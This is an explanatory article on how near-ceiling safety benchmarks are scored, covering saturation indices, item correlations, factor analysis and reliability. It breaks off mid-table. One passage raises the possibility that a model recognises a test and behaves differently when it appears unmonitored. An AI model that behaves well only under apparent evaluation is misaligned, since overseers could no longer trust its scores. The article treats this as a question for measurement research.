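# Item selection and scoring in safety benchmarks where most items nearly always pass

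## How safety benchmarks are scored and why most items end up passed

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for measuring how often a language model does something its developers want to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon or drafting a message to defraud a pensioner. The result is usually one number per model. Public leaderboards run several benchmarks on dozens of models so that readers can compare them. One leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five benchmarks and covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

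On many safety benchmarks, almost every current model passes almost every prompt, which makes the scores hard to use. If two models score 98% and 99%, they may behave differently, or the gap may be due to chance. A model that scores 100% may be safe, or the test may have been too easy to reveal unsafe behaviour.

### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a prompt or scenario and a rule for scoring the response. A response that earns credit under the rule passes, and any other scored response fails. For example, refusing a request for bomb-making instructions passes. When a harmless prompt merely sounds dangerous, answering it passes and refusing it, which is called over-refusal, fails.

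A judge decides whether a response passes. The judge can be a language model, a trained classifier or a string rule that looks for stock refusal phrases. The choice can change the verdict. A reply that opens with an apology and then gives the requested instructions passes a string rule but should fail a good classifier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* results for 29 models list the verdicts of both kinds of judge side by side, so readers can check how much a score depends on the judge.

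Once the judge has graded every response, the results fit in a table with one row per model and one column per item, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. This table is called the response matrix, and the models in it are the cohort. In the invented matrix here, items 1 to 3 are blunt harmful requests. Item 4 puts a harmful request inside a role-play, item 5 disguises one as chemistry homework, and item 6 is a harmless question about how to shoot a portrait in poor light.

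| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Model pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Item pass rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The usual benchmark score is a model's pass rate, which is the simple average of its row. An item's pass rate is the average of its column, or the share of models that pass it. As a working definition, an item is near-ceiling if at least 95% of the cohort passes it. With five models, only items 1 to 3 qualify.

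Averaging hides which items each model failed. In this matrix, models A and D tie at 0.83, though A refused a photographer and D helped with the disguised chemistry. B and C have identical rows, so no weighting of these six items can separate them. Items 1 to 3 make up half the benchmark, but deleting them would lower every score below 1.00 without changing the ranking.

In practice, some judges give partial marks, so a cell in the matrix may hold 0.5, and anyone who wants only zeros and ones has to pick a cut-off. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them still reduce safety to binary pass/fail rates and ignore how severe a failure would be.

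### Saturation and how to measure it

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls it stagnation instead when the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, perhaps because the items are noisy or because every current model lacks the same ability. The paper also proposes a numerical measure of saturation that can be computed from a leaderboard in four steps.

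Start with the standard error of a score, meaning the amount by which the score would typically wobble if the benchmark's authors had drawn a different set of similar items. For a pass rate s, Akhtar and colleagues take

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

where n_eff is an "effective" number of items. Ordinary statistics would put the actual number of items, n, in that place. They use n^α with α = 0.5 by default, which is the square root of n. Their reason is that benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the giants would have almost no measured uncertainty.

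Next comes the standard error of the gap between the best model, with score s₁, and the fifth-best, with score s₅. It combines the two errors:

SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap. The saturation index is then S = exp(−R²). If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to its error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort S values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

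Of the 60 text-based language-model benchmarks scored with the index, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Applying this finding to safety testing takes some care because the benchmarks overwhelmingly test knowledge, reasoning, coding and language. The only clear safety benchmark among them is AIR-Bench, whose prompts are built from the risk categories in government regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, is a borderline case and had moderate saturation, at 0.55. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest are not on the list.

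To see how the index behaves when models pass nearly every item, suppose a safety benchmark has 400 items, the best model passes 99% of them and the fifth-best passes 97%. The two variance terms are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291, which sum to 0.039.

| Items counted as | SE_gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √400 = 20 (the default) | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.81 | High |
| 400 (the full number) | 0.0099 | 2.03 | 0.02 | Low |

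So the same scores on the same items can make a benchmark count as highly saturated or hardly saturated at all, depending on α. R² is proportional to n_eff, so replacing √n by n multiplies the exponent by √n, which is 20 here. Akhtar and colleagues ran this check on their own data. With the full n, the order of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same bin. They note that most of those that moved went to a neighbouring bin, but the worked case skips one bin. Their own example of a benchmark near its ceiling is the mathematics test Math-500, on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Its published index is 0.92, and with all 500 items counted it would be about 0.14, a move that skips two bins.

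The index is therefore reasonably good for ranking benchmarks by how bunched their scores are, but it is a poor basis for saying that a particular benchmark is saturated. The headline figure of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 has the same weakness.

The default also makes the noise look very large. A common test calls two scores different when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and Akhtar and colleagues cite the same threshold. A gap of that size gives S = 0.02, so a benchmark's best and fifth-best models count as different only when S is near the very bottom of the scale. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has an R of only 1.23, although Akhtar and colleagues say it retains strong discriminative power. They also write that the spread at the top of TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, but in their figures the spread is 6.7 points and the standard error is 8.6.

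The formula contains no ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark of mixed tasks, gets an index of 0.99 with scores around 79%, which is stagnation by their own definition. They also report that larger test sets tend to have lower saturation, but this partly follows from the arithmetic, since the number of items is in the denominator of the standard error.

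In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) sensibly conclude from the same data that saturation applies to a particular group of models at a given date, tested under a stated protocol, and that no raw score marks its onset. Saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, but it makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference between models.

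### What the Stanford data hold on safety benchmarks

Finding out which items pass requires the full score matrix, but most leaderboards publish only row averages. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* is an exception. This public collection contains 92.1 million scored responses from 270 benchmarks, including the results behind Stanford CRFM's safety leaderboards, and marks each benchmark as saturated or not.

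| Benchmark | Items | Models | Marked saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 81 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 400 | 81 | Yes |
| XSTest | 450 | 81 | Yes |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | 81 | Yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 7,723 | 66 | Yes |
| BOLD | 994 | 42 | No |

The saturated benchmarks use quite different prompts. Those in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* data are blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and Stanford CRFM included them as a heuristic "lower-bound" that any model ought to clear. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, so a model cannot get a full score by refusing everything. The prompts in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* data come from conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. AIR-Bench is by far the largest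 of the group, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page still marks it as saturated, so its size has not kept it useful for comparing models.

The name HarmBench covers more than one test. The original version uses one of 16 attack methods, which are ways of tricking a model into complying, to present each harmful request. The responses in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* matrix for 81 models come from the leaderboard's version, which puts each request directly and uses a different judge. A high pass rate there means that models refuse when someone asks plainly. It is weak evidence about how they respond to the attacks, which are Stanford CRFM's stated reason for choosing HarmBench.

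Although HarmBench is saturated, 80 of the 81 models passed at least one item and failed at least one. The remaining model got the same result on every item. BOLD checks whether models continue ordinary prompts with toxic text. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BOLD* page marks it as unsaturated, although 10 of its 42 models got the same result on every item. The saturation label therefore cannot be based only on the number of models with uniform results.

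Saturation concerns the top of the leaderboard, while a near-ceiling item is one that at least 95% of the whole cohort passes, weak models included. The two are linked because the average pass rate across models equals the average pass rate across items. If a cohort's average score is 0.99, its overall failure rate is 1%. Items that aren't near-ceiling have failure rates above 5%, so if they made up a fifth of the benchmark, they alone would push the overall failure rate above 1%. More than 80% of the items must therefore be near-ceiling. At an average of 0.98 the guaranteed share drops to 60%, and at 0.95 it is close to zero. Scores above 0.95 are common (67 of 77 models on one benchmark), but a few weak models can still pull many items below a 95% pass rate.

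### Why safety items drift towards the ceiling

A safety benchmark has an intended end point, unlike a mathematics benchmark, whose makers write harder problems once every model passes. Developers want a model to refuse all 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and they train it to do so. A model that still failed a tenth of them would draw strong public criticism.

The prompts are also easy to obtain. HarmBench and XSTest have open licences, so a developer can train on the items or close variants, deliberately or accidentally. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years. This fits that kind of exposure, but the trend was not statistically significant and their data cannot isolate the cause. They also found no sign that keeping a test set private helps prevent saturation, though this evidence is weak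 because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

A full row of passes on a safety benchmark has at least three possible explanations. First, the problem may be solved, at least for requests of this kind. Saturation is then good news, as Akhtar and colleagues say of any valid benchmark whose top scores reflect real mastery. Second, the test may be easy, as with undisguised harmful requests. In the invented matrix, anyone who looked only at items 1 to 3 would call all five models perfectly safe, including D and E. Third, the model may recognise the test. It may have learned these particular wordings, or it may detect signs of an evaluation and behave differently without them.

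The row of ones looks the same in each case, so telling the cases apart takes evidence from outside the matrix, such as new wordings, attacks, or a comparison of behaviour with and without apparent monitoring. Ulurmak and Kurban ask that each claim about models recognising tests state its conditions, denominators and scoring procedure. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, their slides on the saturation study, call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because people then mistake an open question for a settled one.

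### Two purposes of a score

Whether an item that models nearly always pass is worth keeping depends on what the score is for. A score can rank several models by how well they behave, or it can bound one model's failure rate by showing that it is no higher than a stated level. Much of the disagreement about saturated safety benchmarks arises because people have different purposes in mind.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a post on statistical models that predict each pass or failure from properties of the AI model and the item, calls an item that every model passes "useless". This is correct for ranking the current models, because such an item doesn't distinguish between them, and the natural remedy is to replace saturated items with harder ones.

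Every pass helps bound a model's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the model passes n independent items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still 5% serves as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For large n this limit is about 3/n, so a model that passes 400 out of 400 items gets a limit of about 0.75%. Model B in the invented matrix refused all five harmful requests, which only limits its failure rate to 45%. Dropping items 1 to 3 as useless would leave two refusals and raise the limit to 78%, making the safety claim much weaker without changing the ranking.

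The two models from the earlier example, which scored 99% and 97% on 400 items, are nearly indistinguishable by the default index, but one failed 4 items and the other failed 12. Someone deciding whether a model may handle a million requests a day would want to know about a possible threefold difference in failures, even if it takes more items to confirm.

The limit holds only for prompts like those in the test, so a limit of 0.75% on plainly worded requests does not apply to the same requests inside a jailbreak. Benchmark authors choose items by hand rather than sampling them from what users send, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* faults the field for treating the resulting frequencies as calibrated probabilities. Of the benchmarks in that review, 81% cover only risks that their authors defined in advance.

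## How skewed pass rates limit the correlation between items

Correlations between items help show whether a benchmark measures one thing or several. If the models that help with a disguised fraud request also tend to help with a disguised weapons request, a single tendency may cause both failures, and one score can reasonably cover them. The usual measure for two items scored 0 or 1 is the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between their scores. When nearly every model passes, phi can be close to zero even if failures on both items have the same cause, and one model's answer can change it drastically.

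### The variance of an item

Suppose a share p of the cohort passes an item. The average score is then p, so each passing model lies 1 − p above the average and each failing model lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of an item's pass/fail score is 0.25 when half the models pass, 0.16 at a pass rate of 0.80, 0.0475 at 0.95 and about 0.01 at 0.99. An item at 0.99 has roughly a twenty-fifth of the variance of an item at 0.50. Formulas for the reliability of a total score, such as KR-20, also use these variances.

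When an item's pass rate is 1.00, its variance is zero, so the formula for phi divides zero by zero. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, sets the correlation to 0 by convention. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves such items out because the data cannot support an estimate. Leaving them out is safer, because a reader may take a reported 0 as evidence that two items are unrelated.

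### The bounds on phi

Two items have pass rates p₁ and p₂ and failure rates q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂, where item 1 is easier. The pass rates and a, the share of models that pass both items, determine the full 2×2 table of passes and failures.

| | Passes item 2 | Fails item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes item 1 | a | p₁ − a | p₁ |
| Fails item 1 | p₂ − a | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + a | q₁ |
| Total | p₂ | q₂ | 1 |

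If the items were unrelated, a would be p₁p₂. Phi takes the excess over that value and divides it by the two standard deviations:

φ = (a − p₁p₂) / √(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

The share that passes both items cannot exceed the share that passes the harder one, so a is at most p₂. Putting a = p₂ into the formula makes the numerator p₂ − p₁p₂ = p₂q₁, and the maximum is

φ_max = √( p₂q₁ / (p₁q₂) )

For the minimum, the two groups of failing models must overlap as little as possible. When both items are easy, there is room for no overlap at all. Then a = 1 − q₁ − q₂, the numerator is −q₁q₂, and

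φ_min = −√( q₁q₂ / (p₁p₂) )

| Pass rates | Lowest possible phi | Highest possible phi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The highest possible phi between items with pass rates of 0.99 and 0.80 is 0.20, which would normally look weak. It occurs when every model that fails the easier item also fails the harder one. For items with pass rates of 0.99 and 0.95, the lowest possible phi is −0.02, which occurs when no model fails both items but could be mistaken for no relationship.

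In the invented matrix of five models, the role-play item and the chemistry item have a phi of 0.61, the maximum for pass rates of 0.80 and 0.60. The role-play item and the harmless photography question have a phi of −0.25, the minimum for two items at 0.80. Because of these limits, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that phi is not a particularly useful measure for events that either happen or don't. That conclusion is a little too strong for a single pair of items, since the sign of phi is still correct. But the size of phi can mislead an analyst who compares it across pairs with different pass rates.

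Equal pass rates raise the maximum phi to 1.00, but phi can still be low when nearly all models pass both items. Suppose each model has an underlying readiness to refuse each request, and passes when this readiness exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that readiness for two requests is normally distributed across models, with a correlation of 0.5. Phi is 0.33 if half the models pass each item but 0.12 if 99% do, even though the underlying correlation is the same. A low phi between near-ceiling items is therefore poor evidence that their failures have different causes.

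### How one model can decide a correlation

In a cohort of 80 models, about the size of those in the Stanford data, an item with a pass rate of 0.99 has about one failing model. Its correlation with any other item then depends on whether that one model also fails the other item.

| Models that fail the other item | Phi if the single failing model is among them | Phi if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
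| 4 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| 40 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

If two items have one failing model each, phi can only be −0.01 or 1.00, depending on whether the same model fails both. If one model fails the first item and 16 fail the second, that one model has a one in five chance of being among the 16 even when the items are unrelated, and the pair then reaches the highest correlation it allows.

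The single failure may also be due to judge error or chance. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of good responses would produce about 0.8 false failures per item across 80 models, about as many as the true failures on an item with a pass rate of 0.99. A model that answers with some randomness might pass on a second try.

The correlation between an item and the total score has the same weakness. If only one of 80 models fails an item, this correlation equals the number of standard deviations by which that model's total falls below the average, divided by √79 (about 8.9). If the model is two standard deviations below average, the correlation is about 0.22 whatever the item tests, so it reflects the model's total score and gives almost no information about the item.

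Adding models to the cohort can change the results just as much. Suppose that, of 80 models, one fails only the first of two items, another fails only the second, and the rest pass both. Phi is then −0.01. Adding ten weak models that fail both items gives each item 11 failures out of 90, ten of them shared, and raises phi to 0.90. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, observe that statistical factors extracted from AI test results depend strongly on the systems and benchmarks included. They instead grade each item's demands with written rubrics, so the grades don't depend on which models took the test.

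Adding models helps if they differ from each other, but an analyst needs 1,000 models in total to expect ten failures on an item with a pass rate of 0.99. Repeated answers from the same 80 models would give better estimates of how often each one fails, but would not increase the number of models.

### Alternatives to phi

An obvious correction is to divide phi by its maximum. Warrens (2008) proves in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* that this gives Loevinger's H, a much older measure. H equals 1 whenever every model that passes the harder item also passes the easier one, however different the pass rates are. Warrens also shows that Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between judges, becomes H when divided by its maximum, so starting from kappa gives the same result.

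Dividing each correlation by its maximum removes the upper limit but does not make the values comparable. The results below are for items with an underlying correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| Pass rates | Phi | Highest possible phi | Phi divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

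The same relationship can give values from 0.12 to 0.87. The correction also magnifies the effect of a single model. If one model fails the first item and 16 fail the second, H is 1.00 when the model that failed the first item also failed the second, and −0.25 when it did not. The corresponding phi values are 0.23 and −0.06.

#### The tetrachoric correlation

The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1900, estimates the underlying relationship between two items. It assumes that each pass or failure depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity crosses a threshold. The pass rates fix the two thresholds, and the analyst finds the correlation between the hidden quantities that reproduces the observed two-by-two table of passes and failures. If this assumption held and the cohort were large enough, all three rows of the table above would give 0.5.

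Pearson's data on smallpox show how much the choice can matter. Of 2,081 patients, 77% had been vaccinated and 93% recovered. Ekström reports a phi of 0.3 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.6 between vaccination and recovery. Pearson's former student George Udny Yule objected to assuming hidden quantities, arguing that people who had died of smallpox were "all equally dead". Pearson replied that death and recovery were crude measures of the severity of the attack.

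Pearson's reading seems reasonable for refusals, since a model can be close to complying or far from it. A normal distribution is harder to defend, because a cohort of language models often contains several versions of the same model and may include a few that developers deliberately trained to refuse nothing. These models can form a separate clump at the bottom of the scale, and they account for most of the failures on items with pass rates near the ceiling. With only one or two failures per item, an analyst cannot check the shape of the distribution.

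Empty cells cause more serious trouble. The tetrachoric correlation is exactly −1 if no model fails both items, and exactly 1 if no model fails the easier item while passing the harder one. When only one model fails an item, that model either passes or fails the other item, so one of these cells must be empty and every tetrachoric correlation for the item is −1 or 1. A common correction is to add half a model to the empty cell, which avoids the extreme values but makes the result depend on the amount added. Ekström points out that for two unrelated rare events, a small sample may easily contain no joint case, so the tetrachoric correlation is −1 while phi stays close to the true value of 0.

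He nevertheless argues that choosing between the two measures has little effect on the conclusions, because for fixed pass rates, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric value, and both always have the same sign. This argument works for a single table but not for a whole benchmark, because the conversion differs for every pair of pass rates, and switching measures can reverse which of two item pairs has the higher correlation.

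Tetrachoric correlations calculated pair by pair may also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose exactly one model fails each of items A, B and C, and it is a different model each time. Each pair then has a tetrachoric correlation of −1. But if A and B correlate at −1, and so do B and C, A and C must correlate at +1, so no three variables could have these correlations. Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986), in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, warn that tables of tetrachoric correlations are very likely to be inconsistent in this way, and that the problem worsens as item difficulties spread out.

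*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which gave only 29 observations for each of the 91,378 pairs of items. The resulting tetrachoric correlation matrix was invalid, which ruled out the planned kind of factor analysis. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* replaces an invalid matrix with the nearest valid one. This lets the software run, but it cannot supply information missing from the models' answers.

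The same weakness affects searches for faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) averages an item's tetrachoric correlations with all the others and treats a negative result as a sign that the item may be invalid. If only one model fails an item and empty cells count as −1 or 1, the average is positive only when that model fails more than half of the other items. This rule would flag many sound items on a safety benchmark near its ceiling. The paper also uses the item's correlation with the total score, which is less likely to flag sound items because it stays positive as long as the failing model has a below-average total. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) records how often each measure could not be computed, a sensible precaution that separates a weak measure from one that lacked data.

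Tetrachoric correlations are more reliable when each table has many observations. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses them to compare pairs of models on yes-or-no judgements of confidence. Each of its tables counts items, so the sample grows with the length of the benchmark. When a safety analyst correlates items instead, each table counts models, and there are far fewer models than items.

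#### Rank correlations

Rank correlations don't avoid this limit either. Each item has only two possible scores, so all the passing models tie with each other, as do all the failing ones. Giving tied models their average rank only replaces the zeros and ones with two other values, and Ekström notes that the rank correlation then equals phi.

Rank correlations that don't correct for ties are limited even more. Kendall's tau, for example, is the probability that one of two randomly drawn models does better on both items, minus the probability that each does better on a different item. For items scored 0 or 1, *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) gives tau's widest possible range as −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the matching version of Spearman's correlation as −0.75 to 0.75. These limits can be reached only when both items have pass rates of 0.50. If two items have pass rates of 0.99 and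 exactly the same models fail both, tau is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, because almost every pair of models ties.

### Difficulty factors

Factor analysis is a search for a small number of underlying factors that could explain a table of correlations. Items that correlate strongly with each other end up on the same factor, and the analyst names the factor after what the items have in common. Since phi depends on pass rates, items may end up on the same factor only because they are about equally easy.

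Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, showed that the further apart two items are in difficulty, the lower their maximum correlation. As a result, factor analysis of a test with several levels of difficulty tends to produce additional factors, which psychologists call difficulty factors.

In a simple example, 20 models that differ only in how cautious they are respond to four items. Two items are plain requests, one about fraud and one about weapons, and only the least cautious model fails them. The other two disguise the same requests, and the ten least cautious models fail them. The pass rate is 0.95 for each plain item and 0.50 for each disguised item. The phi coefficients are as follows.

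| | Fraud, plain | Weapons, plain | Fraud, disguised | Weapons, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, plain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Weapons, plain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fraud, disguised | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weapons, disguised | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single tendency, caution, generated every result here, but a principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, can make it look like two. The analysis gives each component an eigenvalue, which measures its weight. The eigenvalues here are 2.46 and 1.54, and the rest are zero. A common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, so the analyst would keep both. The second contrasts the plain items with the disguised ones, and the analyst might mistake it for a separate trait, such as "resistance to disguise".

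Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, answered Ferguson by recommending tetrachoric correlations for all factor analysis. This works in our example, where every tetrachoric correlation is 1 and only one factor remains. But the result for the plain items depends on one model. If a cautious model that passed everything else had failed the plain fraud request instead, that item's tetrachoric correlation with each of the others would be −1.

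The limits on phi may also not be the only reason that factors follow item difficulty. In 1941 J. P. Guilford analysed a hearing test in which people told apart tones that differed by 0.5 to 30 cycles per second. He found three factors that followed the size of the difference, which he accepted as distinct abilities. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds this implausible and prefers Ferguson's explanation that the test measured one ability at three levels of difficulty. But Hattie, in *Methodology Review* (1985), reports that Guilford had used tetrachoric correlations, which the limits on phi do not affect. Guessing may have contributed, because it also distorts tetrachoric correlations.

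Hattie favours a more general explanation from the psychometrician Roderick McDonald. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that the score on an item rises in a straight line with the underlying tendency. The score on a near-ceiling item can't, because the chance of passing stays close to 1 for most models and drops only among the least cautious. A second factor then accounts for the curve. In simulations from 1974, McDonald and Ahlawat found that curved relationships can create extra factors, which need not track item difficulty. They also found that a factor that does track difficulty may be real.

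Their last finding matters for safety benchmarks because disguised requests are usually harder than plain ones and different in kind. A factor that separates the two could reflect a real skill at seeing through disguises, or only the lower pass rates of disguised requests. Benchmark authors can test this by including disguised requests that most models refuse and plain requests that many models fail. If the items still group by disguise, a real skill is the better explanation.

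With existing data, an analyst can plot each item's loading (the strength of its link to a factor) against its pass rate. A clear trend is a warning sign that the factor may reflect pass rates. An editorial note to Bond's article describes a stronger check, which is to simulate responses from a model with one underlying tendency and the same item difficulties, and run the same factor analysis on them. Factors that appear in the simulated data cannot be evidence of separate tendencies in the real data. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* applies a similar check to subject areas, testing whether questions from the same subject correlate more than questions from different subjects after allowing for general ability, and comparing the gap with simulated cohorts of the same size. O'Connor, a psychologist who advises on choosing the number of factors, warns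 that one form of simulation check can still let through factors that reflect only similar score distributions.

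## How reliable a near-perfect total score is

A single near-ceiling item gives little information about how models differ, but a total over hundreds of items might still be dependable because chance errors partly cancel out. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variance in scores across a cohort that reflects lasting differences between models rather than noise. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Understanding Reliability*, describe it as the relative consistency of scores. A reliable test puts the same models near the top and bottom each time.

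### KR-20 and a benchmark of 100 items

The usual theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. It assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score (Jo and Wilson, 2026, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*). The variance of observed scores is then the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors, and reliability is the share of observed-score variance that comes from true scores.

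Nobody can observe true scores, so analysts estimate reliability from how well the items agree with each other. For items scored 0 or 1, the standard estimate is Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpq / score variance)

Here k is the number of items, Σpq is the sum of the item variances p(1 − p), and the score variance is the variance across models of the number of items passed. If the items are unrelated, the score variance equals Σpq and KR-20 is 0. If models that pass one item also tend to pass the others, the score variance exceeds Σpq and KR-20 rises towards 1.

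Suppose a benchmark has 90 items with a pass rate of 0.99 and ten with a pass rate of 0.60. The ten harder items correlate with each other at 0.30, and every other pair of items correlates at 0.05. The highest possible correlation between an item with a pass rate of 0.99 and one with a pass rate of 0.60 is 0.12.

| | Ten harder items | 90 easy items | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of item variances (Σpq) | 2.40 | 0.89 | 3.29 |
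| Variance added by correlations | 6.48 | 3.96 | 14.83 |
| Score variance | 8.88 | 4.86 | 18.12 |
| KR-20 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Adding the 90 easy items to the ten harder ones raises KR-20 by less than 0.02, and adding one more harder item instead would have raised it as much. KR-20 slightly underestimates reliability here because the two groups of items measure partly different things. Estimating the noise separately for each group gives a reliability of 0.86 for the whole test, but adding four or five harder items in place of the 90 easy ones would have given the same reliability.

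The easy items reach a KR-20 of 0.83 by themselves, but only because there are 90 of them, and the figure depends on very few models. The average model fails 0.9 of the 90, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a handful of models must fail many items while most fail none. If failures on the easy items were random, with correlations of 0 instead of 0.05, adding these items to the ten harder ones would lower KR-20 from 0.81 to 0.67.

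### Why reliability belongs to a cohort

Suppose 40 models take a 400-item benchmark. Half have a true pass rate of 98% and half have 99%, so their true scores are 392 and 396, with a variance of 4. If each response passes or fails independently, noise adds a variance of about 5.9. Reliability is therefore 4/9.9, or 0.40.

Adding ten weak models with a true pass rate of 80% raises the variance of the true scores to 879 but the noise variance to only about 17.5, so reliability becomes 0.98. The items are the same, and the 98% models are as hard to tell from the 99% models as before. Reliability improves only because the weak models are easy to tell from the others.

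A leaderboard that includes a few old or deliberately unsafe models can have excellent reliability even if its scores can't be used to rank the top twenty models. Anyone comparing the leading models should calculate reliability for those models alone, or report the standard error of each score, which doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

### Tests that everyone should pass

If every model refused every harmful request, as developers want, the score variance would be zero and KR-20 would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero.

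W. James Popham and T. R. Husek raised this objection about school tests in 1969. A norm-referenced test compares people with each other, so it is useful only if their scores differ. A criterion-referenced test compares each person with a fixed standard, as a driving test does, and after good teaching a whole class may score near the top. They argued that a lack of variance is not a defect in such a test, so its reliability should not be judged by measures that depend on variance. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, a commentary on six papers from the following decade, credits them with pointing out that much of traditional test theory worked badly for these tests.

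Popham recalls in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* that Robert Glaser introduced the idea in 1963 to only modest interest, and that nothing more appeared on it until the late 1960s. Competing definitions then multiplied. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) notes that a test could be norm-referenced under one definition and criterion-referenced under another. A safety benchmark is norm-referenced when it is used to rank models and criterion-referenced when it is used to bound a failure rate.

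Popham and Husek were right that a test everyone should pass can be sound despite a low KR-20. But a test with no variance can also be unsound, because a judge that passed every response, however harmful, would produce the same perfect scores.

### Consistency of pass/fail decisions

If the purpose is to hold models to a standard, decision consistency is a natural replacement for reliability. It is the share of test-takers who would get the same verdict if they took an equivalent test again. Wolkowitz and Smith (2024) note in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* that the professional standards for educational testing call for this figure whenever a test sorts people into categories.

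Testing people twice is rarely practical, so in 1976 Michael Subkoviak proposed a way to estimate consistency from one sitting. The analyst estimates each test-taker's true pass rate and uses the binomial distribution to find P, the chance of reaching the threshold. The probability of getting the same verdict twice is P² + (1 − P)², and decision consistency is the average of this probability over the cohort.

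A model meets a 98% threshold on a 400-item safety benchmark if it fails no more than eight items.

| True failure rate | Chance of meeting the standard | Chance of the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
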